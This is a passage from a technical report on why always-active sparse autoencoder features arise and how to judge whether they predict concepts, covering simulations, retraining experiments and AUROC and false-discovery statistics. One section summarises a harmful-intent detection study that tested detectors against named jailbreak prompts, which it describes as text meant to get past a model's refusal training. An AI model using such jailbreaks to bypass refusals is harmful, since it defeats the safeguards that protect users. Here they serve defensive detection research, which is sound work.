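Their proof includes a small example in which the activations contain only two perpendicular quantities, each of size 1. On 40% of tokens only the first is present, on another 40% both are, and on the remaining 20% neither is. The dictionary can use only one feature per token. If that feature points along the first quantity, the dictionary misses the second whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. If the feature instead blends the two in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, it never reconstructs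 a nonzero activation exactly, but the average squared error falls to 0.154, so training favours the blend.

The same happened in a larger simulation with 50 quantities, where an average of 11 were present at once. The most common was present in 34.5% of samples. A dictionary with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture, and the features for the most common quantities were affected most. This mixed dictionary still had a lower average error (2.73) than one built from the correct directions with the same L0 (4.88). An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures but left many features correct. Most of these quantities are dense by the 10% standard, so the result is directly relevant to dense features.

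In real models the correct directions are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relied on indirect measures. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and tested how well small sets of features predicted labelled properties in more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. At lower L0, the average similarity between decoder directions rose sharply, as it had in the simulations when features became mixed.

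A higher L0 may reduce this mixing but also produce more dense features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't count dense features, and Anthropic had no correct directions to measure mixing against, so neither study shows how the two effects trade off. There may also be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some features seemed to become less mixed and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that different features need different firing thresholds.

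Training could also produce a dense feature by mixing rare quantities. If a feature responds to any of n independent quantities, each present on 0.46% of tokens, it fires on a fraction 1 − (1 − 0.0046)^n of tokens. Reaching 10% would take 23 such quantities, but reaching 90% would take about 500. Mixing rare quantities is therefore a more plausible explanation for features just above the dense cut-off than for always-active ones. An always-active feature could mix far fewer quantities if each were common. Seven independent quantities, each present on 30% of tokens, would make it fire on 92%.

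### Removing the dense directions and retraining

If dense features were only a product of the training method, they should appear whatever the activations contain. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025), in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, described it as an open question whether dense features are training artifacts or reflect a real signal. They argued for a real signal, partly because dense features align with the directions along which the activations vary most. In contrast, Smith and colleagues found that interpretability scores fell as firing frequency rose in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. But a low score is ambiguous, because a real quantity that matters on every token may be hard to describe from examples of text.

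Sun and colleagues tested the question directly:

1. They trained a TopK dictionary on activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the features that fired on more than 10% of tokens.
2. They removed from every activation its component in the dense subspace, the set of directions that these features span.
3. They trained a new dictionary on what remained.
4. As a control, they repeated the second and third steps with an equal number of non-dense features.

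They did this for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, each trained on a billion tokens of web text. At both sizes, removing the dense subspace left far fewer dense features in the new dictionary than in the original or the control. Sun and colleagues describe the result as "virtually no dense latents", and *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports that none formed after such a removal.

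A TopK dictionary uses k features on each input both before and after the removal, so the places that dense features had used were open to others. If a sparsity constraint that doesn't depend on how activity is spread across features were enough to create dense features, new ones could have filled those places. Less frequent features filled them instead. Dense features therefore depend on particular directions in the activations as well as on a constraint that allows them.

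The control removes the same number of features, but it may not remove the same amount of variation. Fifty features in 25 opposite pairs span only about 25 directions, while 50 ordinary features can span 50. If the dense directions carry unusually large components of the activations, the control could have removed more directions and still left more of the activations intact. A control matched for variance would show whether density depends on anything beyond the size of these components. The experiment also does not show whether Gemma uses the dense directions in its computation.

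The result may not carry over exactly to the middle of the network, because layer 25 is the last in the model and the number of dense features rises in the last two layers. The experiment also removed all features that fire more than 10% of the time together, so it doesn't test always-active features on their own.

Sun and colleagues also observed that the number of dense features stabilizes within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training doesn't remove them. This rules out noise late in training as the cause, but an early mistake could also persist. In one of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulations, a dictionary that began with too low an L0 still had many incorrect features after the L0 had risen to the right value.

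The other observation comes from comparing dictionaries trained separately on different layers. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the dictionaries' dense subspaces, where 0° means that two subspaces share their directions and 90° means that they have none in common. For features firing on more than 20% of tokens, the angles were small among layers 0 to 4 and among layers 10 to 22. Subspaces built from randomly chosen non-dense features were nearly perpendicular. Separate training runs therefore found similar dense directions in neighbouring layers, which is hard to explain as chance.

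### The same subspace with different axes

Researchers can also retrain a dictionary on the same activations from a different random start. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the new dense features span the same subspace as the old ones, but the individual features are different.

Sparsity explains why training can produce features that fire on most inputs. Suppose two independent quantities lie along perpendicular axes, and each axis has a pair of opposite features, so that a non-zero value of either sign activates one feature. If each quantity is present on 1% of tokens, describing them along their own axes takes an average of 0.02 active features per token. Rotating the axes by 45° spreads each quantity over both, so both axes are in use whenever either quantity is present, and the average nearly doubles to 0.04. For quantities present on 95% of tokens, the same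 rotation raises the average only from 1.90 to 1.995. For quantities present on every token, the average is 2 in both cases, so the L0 penalty, which counts active features, gives no reason to prefer the correct axes.

Reconstruction error can't distinguish the two sets of axes either, because both can rebuild the same vectors. Sun and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that dense features may span the model's own dense quantities without aligning with them. They also suspect that some dense features are noisy mixtures of sparse ones, and regard telling these apart from other dense features as an unsolved problem.

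Across a whole dictionary, the features that fail to reappear after retraining are usually those that fire less often. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also found that these features get worse interpretability scores and that their descriptions more often refer to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Dense features are an exception, so a feature that fires often may still fail to reappear.

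For a researcher studying a concept such as harmfulness, this means the evidence supports the dense subspace better than any single feature in it. Suppose one dense feature measures a quantity exactly, and retraining the dictionary rotates the axes by 45°. If the other quantity in the plane is independent and has the same variance, each new axis has a correlation of only 0.71 with the original quantity. The model's activations are the same and the two axes together contain the same information, but the feature that predicted the concept is no longer a single dictionary entry.

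## Why a feature that always fires can still predict a concept

An always-active feature can separate harmful requests from harmless ones well if it is usually stronger on the harmful ones. But almost any direction in a model's activations separates two groups of texts to some extent, and a researcher who ranks thousands of features looks only at those that separate the groups best, so a high score can be misleading.

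### What firing alone can reveal

Knowing whether a feature fires gives at most H(p) bits of information about any concept, where H(p) is the entropy used earlier to measure how many bits it takes to signal whether the feature is on. This is 1 bit for a feature that fires on half of all examples, 0.29 bits at 95% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Identifying a concept present in half of the examples takes 1 bit, so a feature that fires on 99% of them supplies at most 8% of the information needed.

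The limit on precision described earlier matters more for a rare concept. If the concept covers 2% of tokens and the feature fires on 95%, at most 2.1% of its firings can be on tokens where the concept is present.

A common score for how well a feature separates two classes is AUROC, the probability that a random example of the concept scores higher than a random non-example. Ties count as half, and 0.5 is chance. If the score records only whether the feature fires, then

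AUROC = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

where a and b are the firing frequencies with and without the concept. Feature D in the earlier table of invented features fires on 98% of tokens in harmful requests and 96% in harmless ones, so its on/off AUROC is 0.51.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) describes a similar problem in a comparison of dictionary features with neurons and random directions. A language model wrote passages to match each feature's name, and the test was whether the feature was active on them. Neurons and random directions are active on almost any text, so their accuracy was still 36% to 66% on passages written for a different feature, compared with 2% to 4% for dictionary features. The paper's main comparison avoids this problem by using an AUROC based on activation strength.

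### How strength separates two classes

Suppose a feature's strength is normally distributed, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ on examples of the concept, and μ₀ and σ₀ on the rest. If we draw one example from each class and subtract the second strength from the first, the result is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₁² + σ₀². AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

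AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose a feature has a mean strength of 14 on harmful requests and 10 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 2 on both. Zero is five standard deviations below the lower mean, so the feature fires on practically every request. Using only whether it fires to tell the two kinds apart gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. Using its strength gives an AUROC of Φ(4/√8), or 0.92. If the two kinds are equally common, whether the feature fires gives no information about which kind a request is, but its strength gives about 0.49 bits.

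An on/off test can use this information if the cut-off is in the right place. With a cut-off of 12 instead of 0, the feature catches 84% of harmful requests and flags 16% of harmless ones.

A feature with an AUROC of 0.92 can still be a poor way to flag harmful requests. If only 2% of requests are harmful, about 90% of the requests that activate the feature above the cut-off of 12 are harmless. With a cut-off of 16, 71% of the flagged requests are harmful, but only 16% of all harmful requests are flagged.

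### A linear probe that nobody trained

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations using labelled examples. It computes w·x + b, where x is the activation vector, w is a direction and b is a constant. A feature's pre-activation has the same form, so if the encoder never sets it to zero, the feature's activation is exactly w·x + b. This also applies to a TopK dictionary if the feature is always among the k strongest. Since b is the same for every example, it doesn't affect AUROC.

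An always-active feature therefore works like a linear probe, except that its w is trained to help reconstruct the activations rather than to separate the labelled classes.

A direction can score above chance even if nothing in its training had to do with the concept. If the mean activation vectors of two classes differ by a vector δ, the mean strengths of a feature with direction w differ by w·δ, which is zero only when w is perpendicular to δ. Suppose the activations have 2,560 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the class means are 10 units apart. A probe along δ would separate the classes almost perfectly. A typical random direction has a cosine of about 0.02 with δ, giving an AUROC of 0.56, or 0.44 if it points the other way. The best of 16,384 random directions would reach about 0.71.

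This score would hold up on new examples because the difference between the classes is real, but collecting more data can't show that the direction is special. In a real model, activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the exact figures would differ, but random directions would still be a useful baseline.

Always-active features also have an advantage when a concept is broad. Harmful requests may be about weapons, fraud or stalking, and a sparse feature may respond to only one of these. If it fires on 30% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, its AUROC is only 0.65, because the other 70% of harmful requests tie with the harmless ones. An always-active feature reaches the same score if its mean activation is just over half a standard deviation higher on harmful requests.

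### Which features a ranking finds

Researchers usually score every feature in a dictionary and keep the highest-ranked ones. The choice of score strongly affects whether always-active features are among them. The table compares four scores on three invented features. E is the feature from the example above, F is always active with very large activations, and G is sparse.

| | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
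| Strength on the concept | mean 14, SD 2 | mean 103, SD 20 | 3 on 80% of examples, otherwise 0 |
| Strength elsewhere | mean 10, SD 2 | mean 100, SD 20 | 0 |
| Mean difference | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Frequency difference | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mean difference ÷ sum of variances | 0.5 | 0.004 | 1.67 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Mean difference ranks F above G, although F barely separates the classes. F's activations are so large that a 3% difference between its class means is larger than the difference between G's.

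Real dictionaries also have a few features with very large activations. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) ranks features by activation energy without first subtracting the mean, so a large constant activation counts in full. About half the energy came from 2 or 3 features in TinyStories-33M, 6 to 11 in GPT-2 small and 12 to 16 in Pythia-160M. These features fired in at least 192 of 256 documents, often on punctuation and function words. These counts are of documents, so they don't show that the features fire on 90% of tokens.

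One way to correct for a feature's scale is to divide the absolute mean difference by the sum of the two classes' variances, a rule that *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses as a baseline. This overcorrects, because multiplying a feature's activations by ten multiplies the difference by ten but the variances by a hundred, which cuts the score to a tenth. Cohen's d, which divides the mean difference by a standard deviation, doesn't depend on scale, and neither does AUROC.

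Frequency difference, a − b, ignores strength altogether, so it gives E and F a score of zero. Several recent papers select features this way:

- *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) ranks 131,072 features by how much more often they fire on slang than on literal uses of the same terms.
- Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Controller*, use the rule to find features for steering a model towards positive sentiment or politeness, and treat features that are active on both kinds of text as noise.
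- Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, compare firing frequencies on safety-related prompts and neutral text, and keep the 300 features with the highest contrast scores.

The rule excludes always-active features from such lists, so their absence isn't evidence that they fail to predict the concept.

The choice between these rules also matters for steering, where researchers change a model's behaviour by adding feature directions to its activations. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared the rules on three tasks. For sentiment in Llama 2 7B, steering succeeded 60% of the time with features chosen by mean difference and 47% with features chosen by frequency difference. In Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 47% and 48%. Liu and colleagues also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random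 from the next 100. Some of these sets worked better than the top 100, so a feature's rank is a poor guide to its effect.

Another kind of rule selects features that fire constantly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) keeps features that are active on at least 90% of a task's examples and on at least 90% of queries in most families of prompts. This gave 4 to 78 features for each combination of task and dictionary type. The rule doesn't compare the task with other text, so a feature that fires on everything would qualify for every task. The paper therefore also checks which features the tasks share, and removes features to measure the effect on performance.

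### The best of thousands by chance

Even if no feature had anything to do with the concept, some would score well by luck. With n₁ examples of the concept and n₀ others, the AUROC of an unrelated feature varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12 n₁ n₀))

With 50 examples per class, the AUC of a feature unrelated to the concept has a standard deviation of 0.058 around 0.5, so an AUC above 0.61 would be unusual for a single feature chosen in advance. But if 16,384 such features were independent and had no tied values, the best would reach about 0.73 by chance. With 500 examples per class, the best would reach about 0.57.

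In a real dictionary, most features are silent on most examples, and all the silent examples are tied at zero. If a feature fires on 5 of the 100 examples, its AUROC can't exceed 0.55, even if all five belong to the concept. An always-active feature doesn't have this limit, so it is more likely than a sparse one to score high by chance. The best of 50 independent always-active features would reach about 0.63 by chance alone.

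The simplest safeguard is to choose a feature on one set of examples and score it on another. Examples that resemble each other should be in the same set, or the second score will be too high. *VFUSE* (2026), which looks for signs of virulence in protein models, reports results for a random split and for a split that keeps similar proteins together. A probe on dictionary features had an AUROC of 0.877 with the random split and 0.817, with an uncertainty of 0.10, when similar proteins stayed together. The drop is smaller than that uncertainty, so its true size is unclear.

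A permutation test estimates how high the best feature would score by chance in the actual dictionary, with all its ties and correlations:

1. Score every feature and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels, respecting any groups of related examples.
3. Score every feature again and record the new highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Find how often a shuffled maximum equals or exceeds the original one.

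*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports such a test on about 32,000 features in Qwen3-1.7B. The test compared answers to introspective questions that used philosophical vocabulary with answers to practical questions, such as requests for recipes. The largest mean difference was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

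However, they shuffled individual answers, although the model had answered each of the 40 prompts 100 times. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the shuffled maxima were probably too low. In the worst case, where all answers to a prompt are identical, the correct average maximum would be roughly ten times higher, at about 14. That is still well below 31.55, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

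The same study shows how much a ranking depends on the score. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen selected features using a ranking that averages two standardised comparisons. The feature with the largest raw difference was 15th in that ranking, and the top feature had a raw difference of 11.87.

### Controlling false discoveries

To limit the number of mistakes on a list of features, researchers can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of features tested. With 16,384 features, 50 examples per class and an overall threshold of 0.05, a feature needs an AUROC of about 0.76 to pass.

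A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the features kept. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kq/M, where q is the target rate. It then keeps the features with the k smallest p-values. *VFUSE* applied this to 12,288 features with a target of 5%. The p-values came from the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic is AUROC multiplied by n₁n₀, so the test and the score measure the same thing.

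Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to control the false discovery rate when selecting features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the labels. A classifier receives both versions, and the procedure keeps a feature only if the classifier gives it much more weight than its copy. Using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure kept 129 of 512 features.

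The top-ranked feature fires on 74% of inputs, and seven of the top ten fire on 56% to 74%. These are dense features, though none of the ten is always active. Enkhbayar chose the 512 candidates from a dictionary of 32,768 by mean activation, which favoured features that fire often. The method also models activations as normally distributed, which fits poorly for features that are often exactly zero.

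The method Enkhbayar uses tests whether a feature adds information about the labels beyond what the other candidates provide. It doesn't test whether the model uses the feature, although Enkhbayar calls the selected features "genuine". Enkhbayar describes the rejected features as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature could also fail because another candidate carries the same information or because there were too few examples.

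### Confounds and the harmful-intent study

These statistical tests can't show whether a feature responds to the concept itself or to something else that differs between the two sets of examples. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), the top 100 features by AUROC for reasoning text in Gemma 3 4B all passed a Bonferroni-corrected test. The researchers then injected tokens into text to see what activated these features, and classified 95 of them as at least weakly driven by particular tokens.

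Prompt length can distort scores based on a feature's strength as well as those based on how often it fires. Suppose an always-active feature's strength varies randomly from token to token in the same way in every prompt, and a researcher scores each prompt by its maximum. If harmful prompts have 50 tokens and harmless ones have 20, the largest value in a pair with one of each is equally likely to be at any of the 70 tokens. It falls in the harmful prompt with probability 50/70, so the AUROC is 0.71. Using the mean instead removes this effect, but it wouldn't help with a feature that tracks position in the text, like some of the dense features that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B.

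Formatting can also hide a real difference. Ronge and colleagues found features in Llama 3.1 8B whose activation on the start token can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary text. The start token has no earlier context, so its activation is the same in every prompt. If a researcher includes it by mistake, the feature's maximum activation can be the same for every prompt, and the feature seems uninformative.

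Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind did the most detailed study of these problems for harmful requests. They tested whether features from sparse autoencoders could detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, and whether the detectors would still work on unfamiliar prompts. They expected sparse features to generalise better than a linear probe, which has more freedom to learn accidental differences.

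| | Training and validation | Unfamiliar test set |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful prompts | AIM, a role play, a "cocky genius" persona, an adversarial suffix | Evil Confidant, a prompt by Pliny |
| Instructions that make a prompt harmless | Count its words; ignore one numbered instruction | Repeat it in capitals; find synonyms for key words |
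| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

Jailbreaks are text added to a prompt to get past a model's refusal training. They make harmful prompts look less harmful, while the added instructions keep the harmful wording but change what the user is asking for. A detector that responds only to alarming words should therefore fail on many of these examples.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single features did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Smith and colleagues then combined several features, in one version choosing them by mean difference. About 20 features were enough to fit the training set, but these combinations did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

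Some of the relevant information was missing from the dictionaries. A probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar set.

The study doesn't report how often the best single features fired, so it doesn't directly test always-active features. But the linear probe's near-perfect score shows that harmful and harmless prompts are far apart in Gemma's activations. A feature that has little to do with harm can therefore score above chance more easily, and it could easily still score well below the probe.

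The dictionaries did help find a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca appeared to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. They corrected this and other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They presume the linear probes would otherwise have learned these differences too.

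The flaw was easy to spot because the feature activated on question marks. An always-active feature also activates on texts without question marks, so a researcher would have to compare its strongest and weakest activations to notice the same problem.

A feature can predict well for a similarly narrow reason. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found a feature in GPT-2 small that predicts when the model will fail to complete a sentence with the correct name. The feature's AUROC is 0.839, compared with 0.929 for a classifier trained on the full activation vector, but its signal is tied to the word "keys".

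### The closest published case

There seems to be no well-documented case of an always-active feature ranking first by AUROC for a named concept, so the feature with means of 14 and 10 is only an illustration. The closest case is in a small study. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) ran 85 coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined statements through Gemma 3 4B and looked for features that activated more strongly for one of these labels.

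The dictionary had 16,384 features, with an average of 10.9 active per prompt. Lee chose two features for each label. Each feature had to fire on at least 5% of the label's prompts, have a higher mean log-activation on that label's prompts than on any other's, and rank highly on a standardised version of that mean. The features chosen for coherent statements (477 and 514) and contradictions (941 and 4660) were all active on nearly every prompt, so they account for almost four of the 10.9 active features.

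An always-active feature must have its highest mean on one of the four labels, so it meets the first two conditions for some label. Lee also used the same 85 prompts, which came from only 17 original cases, to choose the features and to show their differences. For a linear probe in the same study, by contrast, Lee kept all versions of a case together when splitting the data and ran a permutation test.

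Several of the dense candidates correlated strongly with the length of the activation vector, by up to 0.91 in absolute value. Lee acknowledges that some of the apparent differences between labels may reflect this overall activation scale. Lee also recorded activations only at the last token of each prompt and used a single prompt template, so features that are active on nearly every prompt in the study could be active much less often in ordinary text. Lee presents the dense features as candidates for further study and doesn't claim that the model uses them.

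## Finding out what an always-active feature tracks

An always-active feature fires on almost all text, so researchers have to study how strongly it fires rather than where. They can relate that strength to simple properties of the text, such as a token's position, and compare the feature's direction with known directions in the model. Sun and colleagues used such checks on dense features in Gemma 2 2B, most of which fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Some of the checks also work on always-active features, but others need changes. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from dictionaries of about 16,000 features each, with one dictionary per layer of Gemma 2 2B.

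### Opposite pairs and signed quantities

It makes sense to look for a partner first, because a feature that is half of a pair is hard to interpret alone. For feature i, the antipodality score mentioned earlier is

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

where e is a feature's encoder direction and d its decoder direction. The scores above 0.9 for most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens weren't specific to one dictionary. Sun and colleagues saw the same trend in GPT-2 and in two layers of Gemma 2 2B, with both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries. The product is also close to 1 if two features are near-duplicates, since both cosines are then close to +1. Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates, but code that computes the score should still check the signs.

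If one feature has direction d and its partner has direction −d, together they add

f_i d + f_j (−d) = (f_i − f_j) d

to the reconstruction. The two never fire on the same token, so f_i − f_j is a single signed number. Each feature may fire on only half of all tokens, yet the quantity they encode is present on all of them.

A researcher should therefore test f_i − f_j against a concept, as well as each feature separately. Suppose the signed quantity has a mean of 1 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Its AUROC is 0.92. The positive feature alone has an AUROC of 0.88, because it is zero on 16% of harmful requests and 84% of harmless ones, which leaves all of these requests tied.

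*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains such pairs as a product of the training objective, using a toy model in which the activations vary along a single line. In the simplest case, the dictionary has an L1 penalty and feature activations can't be negative. The decoder's fixed vector b_dec sets a zero point on the line, one feature covers the values above it, and the other covers the values below. The penalty grows with the average distance from the zero point, which is smallest when the zero point is the median. Each feature then fires on at most half of the tokens.

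An L0 penalty gives no such reason to place the zero point in the middle. Suppose a quantity takes values spread evenly from −3 to 3. If the zero point is at 0, a pair of features encodes the quantity, and one of them is active on practically every token. If the zero point is at −4, a single feature encodes it and is active on every token, at strengths from 1 to 7. The average strength is 1.5 for the pair and 4 for the single feature, but the number of active features is the same. An always-active feature with no partner can therefore still encode a signed quantity, which in this example is zero when the feature's strength is 4.

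Two features with opposite directions may track separate properties rather than one shared quantity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of two dictionaries for a model with known features, found five cases in which the model had stored two separate features along one line with opposite signs. Firing frequencies help to distinguish these possibilities. If the frequencies of two opposite features add up to nearly 100%, some value along the line is present on almost every token. If they add up to 20%, the features may track two occasional properties that share a line, or one continuous quantity that is usually too small to pass the threshold.

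The two ends of a line also don't have to have opposite meanings. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries in which one feature can take both positive and negative values. One such feature in Pythia-1B is positive on a sentence about an education campaign group and negative on text about Murdoch-owned media and on product pitches. The paper warns against assuming that two-sided features generally encode opposed concepts. Its example features were chosen by activation strength, not firing frequency, so they may not be dense.

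### Position in the text

A token's position is relevant to every prediction. For example, a model needs information about how far it is into a sentence to predict a full stop. We would therefore expect a feature that tracks position to be active throughout a text.

The test for this is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. If there are no ties, it is

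ρ = 1 − 6 Σ δ² / (N(N² − 1))

where δ is the difference between a token's rank on the two quantities and N is the number of tokens. Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model. They correlated each dense feature with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text, and counted it as a position feature if |ρ| exceeded 0.4 for any of these.

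The test measures a feature's value as the dot product of the activation vector with the decoder direction, including values below the firing threshold, so it works equally well on a feature that always fires. Features that track sentences and paragraphs appeared mainly before layer 10, while features that track position in the whole text appeared at all depths.

Distance from a newline only roughly measures what some features track. Feature 8680 in layer 5 is strongest at the start of paragraphs, but adding extra newlines for formatting didn't affect it, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. Features that correlate with newlines also tend to correlate with full stops, because the two often occur together. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of these features could be mixtures of two related quantities.

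With a correlation of 0.4, position accounts for only 16% of the variance in a feature's ranks. The test also misses any pattern that rises and then falls, so a feature that peaks in the middle of every sentence could have a correlation near zero. Plotting the average strength at each position would reveal both kinds of pattern.

If a feature that predicts harmful requests also tracks position, researchers should compare its activation on harmful and harmless prompts at the same position. If the difference in activation disappears, position explains why the feature predicted harmful requests.

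### Parts of speech

To test for grammatical categories, Sun and colleagues ran about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with a part-of-speech tag for each word. They then measured how well a token's category predicts whether a feature fires. Both variables are yes-or-no, so the score is

AUC = 1/2 + (P(category | fires) − P(category | silent))/2

Individual categories such as verbs predicted firing poorly. A broader group of "meaningful words", consisting of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, gave an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense features in early layers, above the cut-off of 0.75. An AUC of 0.8 means that the share of meaningful words is 60 percentage points higher among tokens where the feature fires than among tokens where it does not fire.

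Two paired features in layer 2 roughly divide text between them. Feature 15089 fires on words that carry much of the meaning, while feature 13092 fires on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in".

This test can be misleading for always-active features. Suppose half of all tokens are meaningful words and the rest are function words and punctuation. A feature fires on all of the meaningful words and 94% of the rest, or 97% of tokens overall. Meaningful words then make up 52% of the tokens where it fires and none of those where it is silent. Predicting whether the feature fires from the category gives an AUC of 0.76, which passes the cut-off, even though the feature fires on nearly all tokens of both kinds. Predicting the category from whether the feature fires gives an AUC of only 0.53. A better test for an always-active feature is how well its strength predicts the category.

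The early layers also have more features just above the 10% threshold than the middle layers, and most of these extra features relate to parts of speech. The early layers show no similar increase above 20%, so the part-of-speech results are mostly about features that only just qualify as dense.

### The next token's first letter

Some features are easier to understand from their effect on the output than from the text that activates them. The model's unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the final activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W_U by a feature's decoder direction therefore shows which tokens the feature makes more or less likely, if we ignore the final normalization step.

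Sun and colleagues listed the 100 tokens that each feature raises most and the 100 that it lowers most. If at least 90 tokens in either list began with the same character, they called the feature an alphabet feature. Layer 25, the last layer, had 114 alphabet features. Of these, 21 were dense, making up 20% of the layer's dense features. No other layer had dense alphabet features.

One feature fires on 16% of tokens, and 98% of the tokens it affects most begin with R. Other letters have their own features, and the published examples fire on 11% to 16% of tokens. Narrower features fire much less often. For example, one for tokens beginning with "br" fires on 0.6%.

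The test uses only the model's weights, so the result doesn't depend on how often the feature fires. But it can't show when the feature is strong. For instance, a feature that predicts harmful requests might promote words beginning with "I", because refusals often start with "I". Its score on harmful requests would then depend on how the model begins its answers.

### Special directions in the activations

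A feature may reconstruct a large component of the activations without corresponding to any obvious property of the text. Three directions are worth checking to see whether a feature does this.

The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most. Sun and colleagues counted a feature as aligned with it if the absolute cosine similarity was above 0.75. In the layers they examined, one antipodal pair consistently met this threshold. Other dense features lay mostly outside the space spanned by the top five components. The earlier claim by Stolfo and colleagues that dense features align with the main directions of variance therefore holds for only a few of them. Changing L0 or the dictionary size neither removed the aligned features nor produced many more. The aligned features' activations had no obvious interpretation.

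A feature's alignment with the decoder's fixed vector b_dec needs a separate check because principal components describe variation around the mean. An always-active feature with a large but nearly constant strength contributes little to this variation, so it can be missing from the top components. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense features closely aligned with b_dec. They plotted absolute cosines and set no cut-off, but the sign is informative. The earlier example with the zero point at −4 would produce a strongly negative cosine, since b_dec subtracts a constant amount and the feature adds it back on every token. A positive cosine means the feature adds to the component b_dec already supplies.

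The remaining directions are those that W_U nearly ignores. A singular value decomposition of W_U ranks directions by how strongly they affect the output scores. Let U_k contain the k directions with the least effect. The share of a feature's encoder vector e that lies within them is

α_k = ‖U_kᵀ e‖ / ‖e‖

Sun and colleagues used k = 10 and a cut-off of 0.2. In layer 25, 99.6% of features fell below the cut-off. Of those above it, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of the layer's dense features. The cut-off is fairly low, since a value of 0.2 means only 4% of the encoder vector's squared length lies in the ten directions. However, a random vector in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would have an α_10 of about 0.07.

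A last-layer feature can affect the model's certainty even if it uses directions that barely affect the output scores. A component in these directions adds to the length of the activation vector, and the model divides by that length before it applies W_U. A larger component therefore shrinks all the others and makes the prediction less certain. The signed difference between features 13748 and 14325, an antipodal pair in this group, correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The correlation alone doesn't show that the pair controls the entropy, so Sun and colleagues also ran an intervention, which this report covers with the causal tests.

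A feature that tracks output entropy could predict whether a request is harmful if the model is less certain about how to answer harmful requests than harmless ones. Researchers can check whether entropy explains the prediction by comparing harmful and harmless prompts with similar output entropy.

### What remains unexplained

More than half of the dense features in Sun and colleagues' study remain unexplained, but the share varies by layer. In layer 25, the alphabet and output-direction tests alone could account for up to 60% of dense features.

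Passing a test is also weaker evidence than an explanation. The cut-offs are judgement calls, and some features passed two tests, most often those for sentence and paragraph position. Sun and colleagues assigned each feature one type using a fixed order of priority. For a single always-active feature, reporting all its scores is more informative than choosing one type.

Some of the rest may be unexplained because a single feature is the wrong thing to interpret. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously, such as colours, years and days of the week, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations for these concepts form curves or surfaces, and the dictionaries spread each one over many features. The paper warns that someone who looks at one of these features alone may find no meaning in it, or give it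 a meaning it doesn't have.

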